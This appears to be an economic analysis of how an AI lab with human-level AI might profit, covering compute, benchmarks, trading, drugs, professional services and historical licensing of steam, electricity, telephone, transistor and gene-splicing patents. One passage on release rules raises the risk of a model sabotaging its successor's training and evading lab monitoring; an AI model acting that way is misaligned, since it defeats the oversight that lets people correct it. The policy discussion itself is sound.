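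Selling access can also pay for more research chips. Sacra estimates that Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. If serving customers accounted for 30% of that spending, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $5.70. These estimates come from two sources that may not cover the same costs or months, and an extra customer would pay less than the average. Still, a lab that could buy chips freely might get more computing power for research by serving customers than by turning them away. The trade-off in the table is greatest when no more chips are for sale.

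Research can run into limits that money doesn't remove. A lab can run thousands of copies of a human-level system as researchers, but they all need chips for their experiments. Once every chip is busy, another thousand copies will mostly produce ideas nobody can test. Choosing experiments better would help, but a large training run still takes weeks or months. If returns fall faster than in the example, the lab should return to selling sooner.

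Customers provide feedback as well as revenue. They use a model for things its makers would never have tried, and they find out whether a contract was sound or a marketing plan worked. Labs find it hard to train models to make these kinds of judgements. Patel expects public use to also help labs with alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

A lab that wants only a better AI researcher might not need much of this feedback. Its own staff can tell whether the model's research is any good, and Anthropic's staff already account for roughly a third of Claude's use. The lab would need the feedback more if it later wanted to run businesses in law or medicine, because it would have little experience of what lawyers and doctors need from the system.

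A lab that keeps its system for research must still choose later between direct use and licensing. If its lead has grown by the time the next system is ready, the lab can charge more for access or has more time to establish businesses. If rivals have kept up, the lab has given up a year of sales for a better system that competition will soon make cheap.

### Making labs wait, or release first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the law require labs to wait before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Patel supports the idea but would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor.

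Under this amendment, a lab could still take time to make a model safe and wouldn't have to release every model it trained. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for internal research only if Fable had also been available to the public.

Patel's main reason is safety. If a lab doesn't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping someone build a weapon, it shouldn't trust the same monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its successor's training. The two risks differ because the public includes people who want weapons and will keep trying to trick the model, while a lab can choose its staff. But Patel considers the research use more dangerous, because the successor will be able to do everything the current model can and more.

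AdamYedidia found most of this convincing but doubted that a trouble-free release would show that a model was safe for research. The doubt seems fair, especially if the public version refuses research tasks, because the public would then never see how the model handles them.

The two rules would affect a lab's choice differently. Suppose a lab finishes training a model on day 0, needs 60 days to prepare a release, and faces a 90-day period under either rule. The table gives the first day on which the model could help build its successor:

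| Rule | If the lab releases the model | If the lab keeps it private |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Amodei's waiting period | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Patel's amendment | Day 150 | Never |

Amodei's rule would make selling access a little more attractive. For 90 days the lab couldn't use the new model for AI research, the work it most wanted from the model, so it would give up less by letting customers use it. But older models could still help with research, and that research would compete with customers for chips. After 60 days of preparing the release, the lab would also have only 30 days of sales before the wait ended, so it might decide not to bother. A one-year wait would give the lab a much stronger reason to release.

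Patel's amendment would require a lab to release the model in order to use it for research. Any time spent preparing the release would delay the research too, so the lab would want its filters and interfaces ready before training finished. In the example with the chips, the amendment could lead even a lab that would otherwise serve no customers to serve some, because it could no longer get the full value of research without them.

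A lab that followed either rule when its rivals did not would give them a head start. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company has some legal room to do more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

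As described, neither rule would stop a lab from using a private model to make money. Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab could trade with its new model for the 90 days and then use it for research. Under Patel's amendment, a lab could trade with a private model indefinitely but could not use that model for research, so it would do this only if the trading profits were worth more than the faster research.

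## What a lab needs besides the system to earn money in an industry

A lab with human-level AI could put millions of copies to work on new medicines or legal advice, but it would not own hospitals or have a licence to practise law. How much it could earn with the system alone depends on how much work its chips can do and on what else each industry needs.

### How many AI workers one lab could run

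The number of AI workers a lab can run at once is its total output in tokens per second divided by the tokens per second each worker needs.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of all the Blackwell chips, Nvidia's leading AI processors, sold by the end of 2025. Running a large open-weight model, they could produce about 6 billion tokens a second for typical coding agents, but only 500 million for agents that have to keep a very long text in view. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at that date at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI used roughly half of it to serve users. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H100, so that half was equivalent to about a tenth of those Blackwell chips and could produce 50 million to 600 million tokens a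 second.

Epoch AI models capacity as having grown 3.4-fold a year since then, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured a faster rate for agents. If OpenAI has kept its share, it can now produce between 170 million and 2.8 billion tokens a second.

The number of tokens needed to do one worker's job is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 a second. The second counts the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that would fill a person's day. It used 800,000 to 8 million, or 28 to 278 a second over the same eight hours.

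The low column below combines the smallest output with the AI worker that uses the most resources, and the high column does the reverse. An AI worker can run for all 168 hours of the week, so each one counts as 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The wage of $50,000 a year is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's output, tokens per second | 170 million | 700 million | 2.8 billion |
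| Tokens per second for each worker | 278 | 50 | 8.3 |
| AI workers running at once | 600,000 | 14 million | 340 million |
| Equivalent full-time people | 2.6 million | 59 million | 1.4 billion |
| Value at $50,000 a year each | $130 billion | $2.9 trillion | $71 trillion |
| Compared with world labour income | 0.2% | 4.7% | 114% |

The high figure is more than everyone on Earth earns from work, so it can't be a forecast of anyone's income. Pay for office work would collapse long before a lab had added 1.4 billion office workers. The middle figure is easier to believe. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027, running top models, could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A lab with a tenth of those chips would have the equivalent of 14 million to 70 million employees.

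These simplified calculations assume that each AI worker is as good as a person and always has something useful to do. A human-level system might need more computing per token than the open-weight model used in the estimates. The value in the table is what it would cost to employ people for the same work, and the lab would still have to pay for its chips out of that amount.

That last cost isn't trivial at present. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model, lists $40 per million tokens written and $8 per million read, or $0.20 per million if the model has read them before. A worker from the middle column writes 1.4 million tokens in eight hours. If it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and four-fifths of those are repeats, the day costs about $120. A person paid $50,000 a year costs $200 a day. The lab pays less than its own list price, but the saving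 over a person is still much smaller than in the old comparison of a line of code.

### What AI can finish without help

The best evidence on whether these workers could replace people comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human judges compare each result with the professional's and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

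| Date | Best model tested | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is very fast progress, though the next-best models that Anthropic lists, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21%.

A lab selling this work would also have to know which projects had succeeded. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one failed project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this.

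Checking the system's work and discarding failures raises the cost of each acceptable project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and clients had originally paid freelancers $600 on average. With a success rate of 15.8%, a lab that spent the full $150 each time would pay about $950 for each acceptable project. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would pay about $360, plus the wages of the people who checked the work and rejected the other 59%.

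The projects are also more clearly defined than most jobs. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that each project comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and that the agent never has to ask the client anything. Most of the projects are visual, because the judges need something to look at. Even a perfect score would therefore not mean that AI could do a designer's whole job, let alone a lawyer's.

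Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to a whole job by giving them tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

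An agent that earns two-thirds of the marks can be worth much less than two-thirds of a worker. If a job has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time. The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of wages on this idea in 1993, naming it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The same arithmetic explains how scores can jump so quickly. If the agent's success rate at each step rises to 99%, it completes 82% of the jobs without a mistake.

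In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. A lab could therefore have a system that meets the definition and still be unable to run a hospital.

### Why the scarce part of a business gets paid

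Most products need several kinds of work together, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. For example, each new product in some industry might need one design and one safety test, and sell for $100. If D is the number of designs and T the number of tests available in a year, output is the smaller of the two:

output = min(D, T)

Suppose each product in an industry needs one design and one test. With 100 designs and 150 tests, the industry makes 100 products. If an AI system then increases the number of designs a hundredfold, to 10,000, output rises by half, to 150 products, because the industry can still run only 150 tests.

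The money also shifts from the designers to the test laboratories. At first, designs are scarce and there are 50 spare tests, so the laboratories have to compete for work and can't charge much above their costs. The designers keep most of the $100. Afterwards, there are thousands of spare designs and no spare tests. If several AI labs have designs to test, they will bid against each other for slots until a test costs nearly the full $100.

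An AI lab with no rival would do better. As the only buyer of tests, it could probably pay the laboratories' owners little more than they got before. The bargaining power of a bottleneck's owner therefore depends partly on competition between AI labs.

A system can also ease a bottleneck that the lab doesn't own. For example, 150 tests yield 12 working products if 8% of the designs succeed, but 24 if the system picks better designs and raises the success rate to 16%. High prices for testing encourage people to build more test laboratories, so some bottlenecks last only until those are built. The supply of land and legal permits is much harder to increase.

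### Trading: a quick start and a low ceiling

Trading is the easiest industry for a lab to enter. The lab needs capital, market data, brokers and some compliance staff, all of which are available on the market, and it could earn its first income within weeks or months.

The size of the trading industry limits how much a lab could earn from it. By a rough estimate, the world's trading firms earn about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, and the largest earn up to $50 billion. The $200 billion is about three times Anthropic's annualised revenue but less than 0.2% of world output, and firms have to pay for salaries and technology out of it before they make a profit.

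A single strategy can absorb only a small part of that, because a large buyer pushes up the price it pays. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, charges simulated traders for this with a square-root rule. If a stock typically moves by a fraction σ in a day and V dollars of it change hands, an order of Q dollars costs an extra σ√(Q/V) per dollar. A trader who expects the stock to gain a fraction e then makes:

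profit = Q × (e − σ√(Q/V))

For a stock with daily moves of 2%, daily trading of $1 billion and an expected gain of 0.5%, ignoring other costs:

| Size of order | Extra cost per dollar | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | $4,400 |
| $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33% | $46,000 |
| $50 million | 0.45% | $26,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$132,000 |

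The most profitable order is about $28 million, and a larger one would earn less. A lab would need about 86 trades like this every working day to earn $1 billion a year, which seems possible. To earn $100 billion, it would need more than 8,600 a day, and far fewer stocks than that are traded so heavily. Better forecasts help more than extra capital because the largest possible profit on a trade rises with the cube of the expected gain. A system that doubled the expected gain from 0.5% to 1% could make eight times as much per trade.

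One example is the Medallion fund, which Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has run since 1988. Gregory Zuckerman, a journalist who wrote a history of the firm, puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later bought out those who remained, so the fund now manages money almost entirely for the firm's own people. Renaissance also paid out profits regularly to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

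If Renaissance had been able to reinvest the profits, $10 billion growing at 66% a year would have become about $1.6 trillion in a decade. The firm evidently didn't think its strategies could absorb anywhere near that much money. It sold outsiders access to other, larger funds, with far lower returns.

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the best real example of the direct-use view. Renaissance kept a better system private, used it for decades and became extremely rich. But a 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, about a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue from customers. A lab might find many more strategies than Renaissance did, though it would be looking in markets where Renaissance and its rivals already trade.

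### Tests of AI traders

Current models may not be able to trade well. Wang ran six models through a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and decided once a week which of 56 large American stocks to hold. In 91 runs, none earned a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market and to broad investing styles can't explain. Their decisions did about as well as picking a random stock from the same sector.

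The agents bought the stocks with the most favourable headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

An earlier test, *StockBench* (2025), was more encouraging. Over four months, most models beat a buy-and-hold strategy, and several gained more than 2% while buy-and-hold gained 0.4%. That difference is small compared with the effect of chance in Wang's longer tests, where two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

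Backtests (simulated trading on old data) can also make an agent look better than it is by letting it use information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold after bad. When the news was matched to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade, because it could trade at the closing price on headlines that came out that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade. A model may also remember what happened. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed the direction of stock movements in 2022 correctly 75% of the time.

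Wang's results are a good reason to doubt that anyone can make money by showing a model the headlines. They are weaker evidence about a lab, because Wang tested small and mid-sized models that used public information and made one decision a week. A lab would use its strongest system to write trading software and look for unusual data. Wang's agents did follow instructions reliably. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash during uncertain markets, it held less stock in every comparison. For now, such agents may be more useful as a cheap way to carry out a good idea that someone already has.

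### Drugs: years of waiting

A drug can earn far more than a trade, and its patent can outlast the lab's lead. But getting a finished candidate approved takes about twelve years, according to Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He thinks AI could cut this to seven or eight.

He attributes roughly 40% of the time to delays in handling information and running operations. The remaining 60%, just over seven years, goes on tests in cells, animals and people, which are limited by the speed of biological processes. So the forecast of seven or eight years already assumes that AI removes nearly all the other delays. A more capable system would save hardly any more time unless regulators accepted shorter trials.

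Failure is the other large cost. Narasimhan thinks the share of candidates that succeed could rise from 8% to 16%, mainly through better predictions of safety. Suppose a candidate would be worth $1 billion on the day of its approval, and an investor wants a return of 10% a year. Before subtracting the cost of trials, the candidate is worth about $25 million today if approval is twelve years away and the chance of success is 8%. It is worth about $78 million if the wait is seven and a half years and the chance is 16%.

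That would make a lab a much better drug developer than today's companies, if it could raise the money. The large firms together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. A lab with a dozen candidates in trials would have to pay for all of them for years and could expect about two to become drugs.

AI is already good at some of the early steps of drug development. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and outside laboratories found at least one working design for each of 14 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The work took Claude a day or two, while specialists have historically needed weeks or months. But Anthropic describes binding as only the first step towards a drug, and says many delays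 in development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. Saving two months at the start of a twelve-year process is useful, but it isn't enough on its own to turn a lab into a drug company.

A lab that can't wait for a drug to reach the market could sell a promising drug candidate to a pharmaceutical company after the early trials, as many small biotechnology firms do. It would get money within a few years but give up a large share of the eventual profit to the company, which would run the later trials. This option falls between using the system directly and licensing it, because the lab keeps the system private but leaves the most expensive complementary assets to the pharmaceutical company.

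### Software and professional services: customers and blame

The world spends more than $1 trillion a year on software. Software needs no clinical trials, and a lab could build and sell an app in weeks. Customers and their data are harder to get. Established firms already have them, and a large company may take a year or more to replace its accounting system.

The system also has to work unattended. The highest score Anthropic lists on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is 53.9%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with Fable 5.2 at 51.4%. A payroll program with that record would soon lose its customers. Human-level AI would presumably do much better, but a cautious buyer might still want to see several years of correct payrolls first. More computing power can't shorten that wait.

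In law, accounting and medicine, the client also pays for someone to be liable for mistakes. If a lab reviewed contracts for $500 each and one review in a thousand contained a mistake that cost the client $1 million, the lab could expect to pay an average of $1,000 in compensation per contract, twice its fee. A human lawyer who made the same mistakes would have the same problem. But a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a more attractive company to sue than a small law firm, and one flaw in its system could repeat the same mistake for thousands of clients at once.

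The law bars outsiders from some of these fields. In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm, so a lab could sell software to one but couldn't buy it. A registered accounting firm must sign audits of public companies. A lab that wanted the profits would have to work with licence holders or persuade legislators to change the rules, which the licence holders would probably oppose.

### Factories, mines and land

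Physical industries are the hardest to enter with intelligence alone. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. AI could help with the design, the paperwork and the search for ore, but construction would still take time and neighbours would still have the right to object.

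Some of the largest profits come from owning something nobody can reproduce. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2024 because it controls enormous oil fields that are cheap to pump. A lab could help Aramco pump more cheaply, but it couldn't create comparable oil fields. Similarly, if AI doubled the profit from farming and several farmers had the system, they would bid up rents as they competed for fields, and much of the gain would go to landlords.

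Robots could ease part of this bottleneck. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. If robots could do most manual work, a lab could also supply physical labour. But somebody would have to manufacture the robots, and the robots would need sites to work on.

The industries compare roughly as follows. The profit figures are for scale only. They are based on assumed profit margins of 50% of trading revenue, 25% of software sales, and 20% of world spending on medicines (at least $1.5 trillion) and on law, accounting and consulting (well over $1 trillion).

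| Industry | Rough yearly profit today | Main bottleneck | Time to first income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | $100 billion | How much money each strategy can absorb | Weeks or months |
| Drugs | $300 billion | Trials and their failures | 7 to 12 years, or a few years if the lab sells its candidates |
| Software | $250 billion | Customers, their data and their trust | Weeks for an app, a year or more for a large firm's core system |
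| Law, accounting and consulting | $200 billion | Licences, liability and reputation | Months, where the law allows it |
| Physical industries | Probably more than the rest combined | Plant, permits and land | Several years |

Profits in trading, drugs, software and professional services add up to $850 billion, or about 0.7% of world output. Even a lab that took all of them would be far from capturing most of the gain from human-level AI. It could earn more than today's firms do if it also kept the wages its system saved, but it would have to prevent those savings from going to customers, rival labs and the owners of whatever was still scarce.

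### Buying or hiring what is missing

A rich lab could buy what it lacks, for example by acquiring a drug company or hiring a bank's best traders. This works well for ordinary things with many suppliers. Brokers, cloud storage providers and contract laboratories compete for business, so a lab can buy their services at close to cost. Anthropic didn't need its own laboratory to test its proteins.

Scarcer assets are more expensive. A lab could get them by buying a company, but the owner won't sell for less than the company is worth without the lab, and buyers of listed companies usually pay about 30% more than the market price. A firm that earns $4 billion a year and has a market value of $50 billion gives its investors an 8% return. With the 30% premium, the lab would pay $65 billion, which at 8% costs $5.2 billion a year. If the AI system adds x billion dollars to the firm's yearly profit,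 the lab is left with 4 + x − 5.2, or x − 1.2, billion dollars a year. If the lab instead licensed the system and could charge half of the added profit, it would get x/2 billion dollars a year without spending the $65 billion.

| Profit the system adds each year | Lab's yearly gain from buying the firm | Lab's yearly gain from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
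| $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $6 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.0 billion |

On these assumptions, buying a firm pays better only if the system raises the firm's profit by more than 60%. That would be hard to achieve at a company whose profit depends mainly on patents it already holds, but perhaps not at one that spends most of its revenue on office staff.

The seller's price also depends on how much the seller knows about the lab's system. A lab that bought a company before anyone realised how good its system was might pay only the usual premium. Once investors understood that AI had made trial capacity or mining permits more valuable, they would bid up the price of every company that owned them. If two labs had equally good systems, each would bid up to the full value of the firm with the system installed, which is $125 billion in the last row of the table. The old shareholders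 would then get the whole gain, leaving none for the winning lab.

Some sellers would have to accept less. For example, a lab could cheaply buy the contracts and records of a software company whose customers expect to replace its product soon. But the price would be low because those customers might well leave anyway.

A lab's cash also limits which firms it can buy. The $131 billion that Anthropic had in cash would buy two firms like the one in the example, with nothing left for chips, and each of the largest drug companies would cost more than the full $131 billion. A lab could pay with its own shares, but the sellers would then own part of the lab and share in its later profits. Large takeovers also need approval from competition authorities, which can take a year or more, far longer than a lab's lead usually lasts.

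## How earlier general-purpose technologies were sold

The owners of earlier inventions also had to decide whether to sell access or run businesses themselves. Steam power, electricity and the transistor are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further invention in the industries that use it. Their inventors rarely owned the mines and factories that could benefit most from them. Most sold access, charging for it in very different ways, and a few built large businesses of their own.

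### Steam: a third of the coal saved

The first practical steam engines wasted most of their heat because they warmed and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. James Watt's design, which he patented in 1769, cooled the steam in a separate vessel and burned far less coal. Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt partnered with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer. Their best customers were the copper mines of Cornwall, which had to pump water out of deep shafts and ship in coal from Wales.

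Boulton and Watt made little from building steam engines. A mine's investors bought most of the parts and put up the engine house, while the partners provided drawings, supervision and a few critical components at cost. They profited from a yearly fee of one-third of what the mine saved on coal compared with using an older engine.

*Power & Profit* (O'Sullivan, 2021) reproduces Boulton and Watt's calculation for the Chasewater mine in 1777. Two old engines would have burned 6.5 weys of coal a day (the wey was a measure of volume), and one of Watt's did the same work with 2.5. At £2.575 a wey, the mine saved £10.30 a day, or about £3,090 a year. Their one-third share of the saving came to roughly £1,030.

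In theory this licence is close to ideal, because the fee rises with the value of the invention and the inventor doesn't need to know how to run a copper mine. But the mine owners were asking for lower fees almost as soon as the engines started working.

The main problem was that savings were measured against an older engine. For one engine at the Poldice mine, O'Sullivan finds that the old type would have burned up to four times as much coal. The mine was therefore supposedly saving up to three times its actual coal bill, and a third of that saving could be as large as the bill itself. Yet Poldice could never have afforded to run the old type, because it would have made enormous losses and closed. The engine was worth only the profit it allowed the mine to make, which in a bad year was nothing.

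A lab that charged for labour saved could run into the same trouble. For example, a company might pay lawyers $300 per contract to review its 10,000 most important contracts, or $3 million a year. If an AI system could review a contract for $30, the company might have it review all 100,000 of its contracts, which would also cost $3 million. Lawyers would have charged $30 million for that, so on paper the company saves $27 million. A third of that is $9 million, three times what the company used to spend on contract review.

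The fee also came due at bad times. Mines pumped the most water in winter, when they produced the least copper, and their owners learned what they owed only afterwards (Nuvolari 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). Few people could follow the tables used to calculate the bills. Boulton reported being told that only one mine captain in the county understood them, and some investors thought the tables had been made complex to cheat them.

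Boulton and Watt ended up bargaining with each mine separately. They charged Poldice a fixed £1,500 a year, which rose to £2,000 in 1785 after the mine installed a third engine. Boulton also drafted a fee linked to the mines' profits, but he worried that the mines would doctor their accounts to show losses, and the partners never introduced it. In 1784 he expected Cornwall to bring in £12,000 a year. Annual payments peaked at £9,241 in 1786 and then declined.

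### When the customers' market collapsed

The engines helped create a copper glut. Cornish output rose from an average of 3,500 tons of copper a year in the early and mid-1770s to 4,800 tons in 1786. Over roughly the same period, the mines on the Welsh island of Anglesey tripled their output without steam engines, because their ore was near the surface. Thomas Williams, who ran the Anglesey business, told Boulton that he could sell copper at £50 a ton without a loss, while the Cornish needed £80.

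Boulton and Watt owned shares in some of the mines, and in 1785 Boulton helped set up the Cornish Metal Company, which agreed to buy all of Cornwall's copper ore at a set price. The mines responded by digging up more than the company could sell. The company then sharply cut the price it paid, and mines began to close. In October 1787, 400 miners who blamed the men behind the scheme marched on Truro, and Boulton left by the back way to avoid them.

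Boulton and Watt licensed their invention and left the mining to others, but they still bore much of the risk of the copper business. A lab whose fees depended on its customers' savings or sales would be similarly exposed to the risks of their businesses. Charging by the token offers some protection, since customers owe the fees whether or not they make a profit, but a customer that closes stops buying tokens.

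Boulton and Watt won a long court battle over their patent in 1799, but after the patent expired a year later, the Cornish mines ordered no more engines from them. From 1811 the mines published monthly reports on how well each engine performed, so that engineers could copy the best designs. Watt's engines had raised up to 26 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. By the 1840s the Cornish average was above 50 million, and the best engines passed 100 million.

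Nuvolari takes this as evidence that the patent had held back invention, since the partners had refused to license engineers who wanted to improve on Watt's design. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. Bottomley, in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, also rejects the claim that the patent held back invention. Either way, efficiency at least doubled after the patent expired, and Boulton and Watt could not charge for any of that improvement.

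### Electricity: shares instead of cash

Thomas Edison's backers formed the Edison Electric Light Company in 1878 to hold his lighting patents. The company couldn't afford to build a power station in every American town, so it licensed local companies to do it. A local company usually paid for its licence partly in its own shares, and it bought its dynamos and lamps from Edison's factories.

Paying in shares suited the local companies, which needed their cash for machinery and copper wire. It also let Edison's company benefit from the long-term growth of each town's demand for electricity without running a power station there. But shares in a small-town lighting company were hard to sell. General Electric, formed in 1892 by merging Edison's business with a rival, had to sell a large block of these shares far below face value to raise cash in the financial panic of 1893.

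Edison had less control of the technology than his patents gave him on paper. He received his main lamp patent in 1880, but rivals kept making lamps during the long court case. He didn't win a final ruling until 1892, and the patent expired two years later. By then George Westinghouse was selling alternating current, which could carry power much further than Edison's system.

Much of the gain from electricity came later. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half. To benefit fully, owners had to replace the central shaft that ran everything with a motor for each machine, and rearrange the building around the flow of work. They paid for these changes themselves, long after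 Edison's lamp patent had expired.

### The telephone: from renting to owning

Alexander Graham Bell's backers rented out telephones rather than selling them. Their first advertisement, in 1877, offered a pair for $20 a year for social use and $40 for business use. Because they kept ownership, they could charge businesses more than households for the same device, and nobody who rented at the lower price could legally resell it. An AI lab would struggle to copy this because it can't easily tell its customers apart.

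Bell's company licensed local businesspeople, who raised the money for wires and switchboards and paid it rent on each telephone. As their licences came up for renewal, the company offered permanent ones in return for large blocks of shares. It also bought the manufacturer Western Electric in the early 1880s. Over about two decades, the company went from licensing the telephone industry to owning it.

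After Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies appeared and prices fell. By 1907 the independents served nearly half of America's telephones. But Bell had the long-distance lines and the networks in most large cities, and for years it refused to connect many of its rivals to them. It recovered much of the market, partly by buying competitors. In 1956 it still controlled 85% of local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

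The telephone is probably the best historical evidence that a company can turn a temporary lead into a lasting business. But Bell's company took most of its 17 years of patent protection to do this, and it stayed in one industry.

### The transistor: a cheap licence under threat of a lawsuit

By the middle of the 20th century Bell's company, now AT&T, owned Bell Labs, perhaps the world's best industrial laboratory. In 1947 researchers there invented the transistor, the tiny switch on which modern computers depend. AT&T could have kept it for telephone equipment, or charged a lot for it.

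AT&T held a nine-day course on the transistor in April 1952 for more than 100 people from 40 companies. Thirty of the companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. In 1950 the royalty was 5% of a transistor's price, and AT&T cut it to 2% in 1953. The 30 advances came to $750,000, less than 0.03% of AT&T's operating revenue in 1956.

AT&T had an unusual reason to keep its prices low. The American government had sued it in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment and wanted to split it up, and AT&T's managers feared that high prices would draw attention to its power. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its factories but had to license all its existing patents without royalties to nearly everyone, and it could no longer enter industries outside telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3%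 of those then in force in the United States.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched each Bell patent with others of the same age and field that had previously been cited equally often, and then compared new citations. From 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. Young and small firms and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

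Almost none of it was in telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies kept buying from AT&T's own factory, so a rival with a free licence could make better equipment but had almost nobody to sell it to. A similar barrier would protect a lab that already owned a business with loyal customers and make entry harder for a lab that didn't.

For the transistor itself, the jump in later invention began in 1953, soon after the first licences, with no clear further jump when royalties fell to zero in 1956. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, conclude that Bell's licences and training courses both mattered, and that the exact royalty mattered less.

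The estimated increase in citations for transistor patents is 52%, but Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking that figure at face value, because such an exceptional invention might have attracted more attention anyway. Citations also don't measure profit. Gordon Teal, a Bell researcher, left for Texas Instruments, then a small company, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start a firm in California. New companies took advantage of the transistor and built the chip industry, but AT&T was legally barred from most of the markets they went on to serve. We therefore can't tell from this case whether AT&T would have earned more by keeping the transistor to itself.

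### Gene splicing: a university's licence and a founder's company

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a practical way to insert a gene into a bacterium so that the bacterium would make the protein the gene encoded. Stanford handled the patents for both universities. It had no drug factory and did not want one, so it licensed the method to any company that asked.

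The first licensees of the Cohen-Boyer patents on recombinant DNA, in 1981, paid $10,000 to sign and $10,000 a year, plus a royalty of 1% or less on the sales of most finished products. *Lessons from the Commercialization of the Cohen-Boyer Patents* (Feldman, Colaianni and Liu, 2007) counts 468 licensees by the time the patents expired in 1997. Those companies sold about $35 billion of products, and the universities received $255 million, or 0.7% of sales. The low price was partly deliberate, since a company with a cheap licence had little reason to challenge the patents in court.

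Boyer also took the other course. In 1976 he and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make products with the new methods. Its scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and Genentech licensed it to Eli Lilly for a royalty instead of trying to sell it. Lilly already had the factories, the experience with regulators and the diabetic patients. Genentech first sold a drug under its own name, a human growth hormone, in 1985. A small company could manage the sales because only a few specialists prescribed it.

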